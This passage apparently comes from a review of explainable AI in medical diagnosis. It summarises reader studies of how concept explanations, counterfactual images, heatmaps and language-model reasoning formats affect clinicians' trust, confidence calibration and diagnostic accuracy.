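Chanda and colleagues tested something close to a concept-based explanation in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023; final version 2024). Their system names the features of a skin lesion that dermatologists look for and marks where they are. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with both the answer and its explanation. Adding the explanation did not make the clinicians more accurate than the answer alone did, but it increased their confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

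A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did find an improvement. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images. Compared with the AI's answer alone, explanations raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles) by 2.8 percentage points, or about half an image per dermatologist. The two studies give stronger evidence that explanations increase trust than that they increase accuracy. Neither study let the clinicians change a concept to see how the prediction responded.

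*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several linked concepts and example images to better decisions as well as better ratings, while attribution maps more often improved only the ratings. In one study of brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, so the explanation added only 0.8 percentage points. The review compares methods across different tasks and readers, so it can't establish that concepts work better than attribution maps. Many of the studies are also small, and the reviewers count any with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

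The most direct evidence for counterfactual images comes from a study of 118 people without medical expertise. In *GANterfactual* (2022), Mertes, Huber and colleagues explained a pneumonia classifier with either altered X-rays or heatmaps from LIME or relevance propagation. People who saw the altered X-rays understood the classifier better and were more satisfied and trusting. This supports the claim that showing a change can explain more than marking a region. But the study tested lay people and whole-image changes, so it doesn't show whether a pathologist would gain as much from editing a concept on a slide.

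Many explanation methods are never tested in a reader study. Pesapane and colleagues sorted the 14 studies in their mammography review by the highest level of validation each had reached.

| Level | What the study tested | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether explanations look right | 5 |
| 2 | Explanations measured on the study's own data | 7 |
| 3 | Explanations on data from another source | 2 |
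| 4 | Effect on readers or clinical workflow | 0 |

The search found only 54 records and excluded conference papers, so it may have missed a few reader studies. Even success at level 4 wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful.

### Why preference, trust and accuracy diverge

Preference is the easiest of the three to measure. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of clinical scenarios, found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning, which describes what would have led to a different answer. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024) found that medical professionals rated Grad-CAM above LIME for coherence and trust. Neither result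 shows which explanation leads to better diagnoses.

Clinicians may also want guidance on using a model's output, which no account of the model provides. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians cared more about what to do with the output in their own setting.

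Trust affects accuracy by making readers more willing to switch answers. If an explanation raises trust equally in right and wrong advice, both *s*_R and *s*_W go up, and accuracy may rise, fall or stay the same. An explanation helps readers judge the AI better only if it looks different when the AI is wrong and they notice the difference. An unfaithful heatmap can look reassuring because it highlights a tumour when the classifier used a scanner mark. A heatmap can also look reassuring when it faithfully highlights a real patch in the lung that the classifier has mistaken for pneumonia. A heatmap over the wrong organ is easier to reject, but in Jabbour and colleagues' study even biased predictions with heatmaps misled many clinicians.

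Explanations can also affect how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI. The explanations helped physicians know when they were likely to be right, but didn't make them right more often than seeing the AI's answer alone. When the advice was wrong, written explanations made lay people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

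Explanations in a familiar format can still mislead clinicians. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues of radiologists using a language model. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic results. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use every day, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Cinà and colleagues recommend training users to avoid such mistakes, but a trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that training has limits. According to Bihorac, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, then worked through six written cases. Those who received flawed AI advice in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only accurate advice. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

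*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats deference to AI as dependent on the user and the task rather than inevitable. Hospitals can control whether clinicians see the AI's output before or after forming their own view. In Xu and colleagues' study, the share of physicians who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw written explanations first, though final accuracy did not differ significantly overall. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the explanation. *Calibrating Reliance* used that order with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. AI advice raised their accuracy by two percentage points, but appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, mainly because they ignored advice they should have taken.
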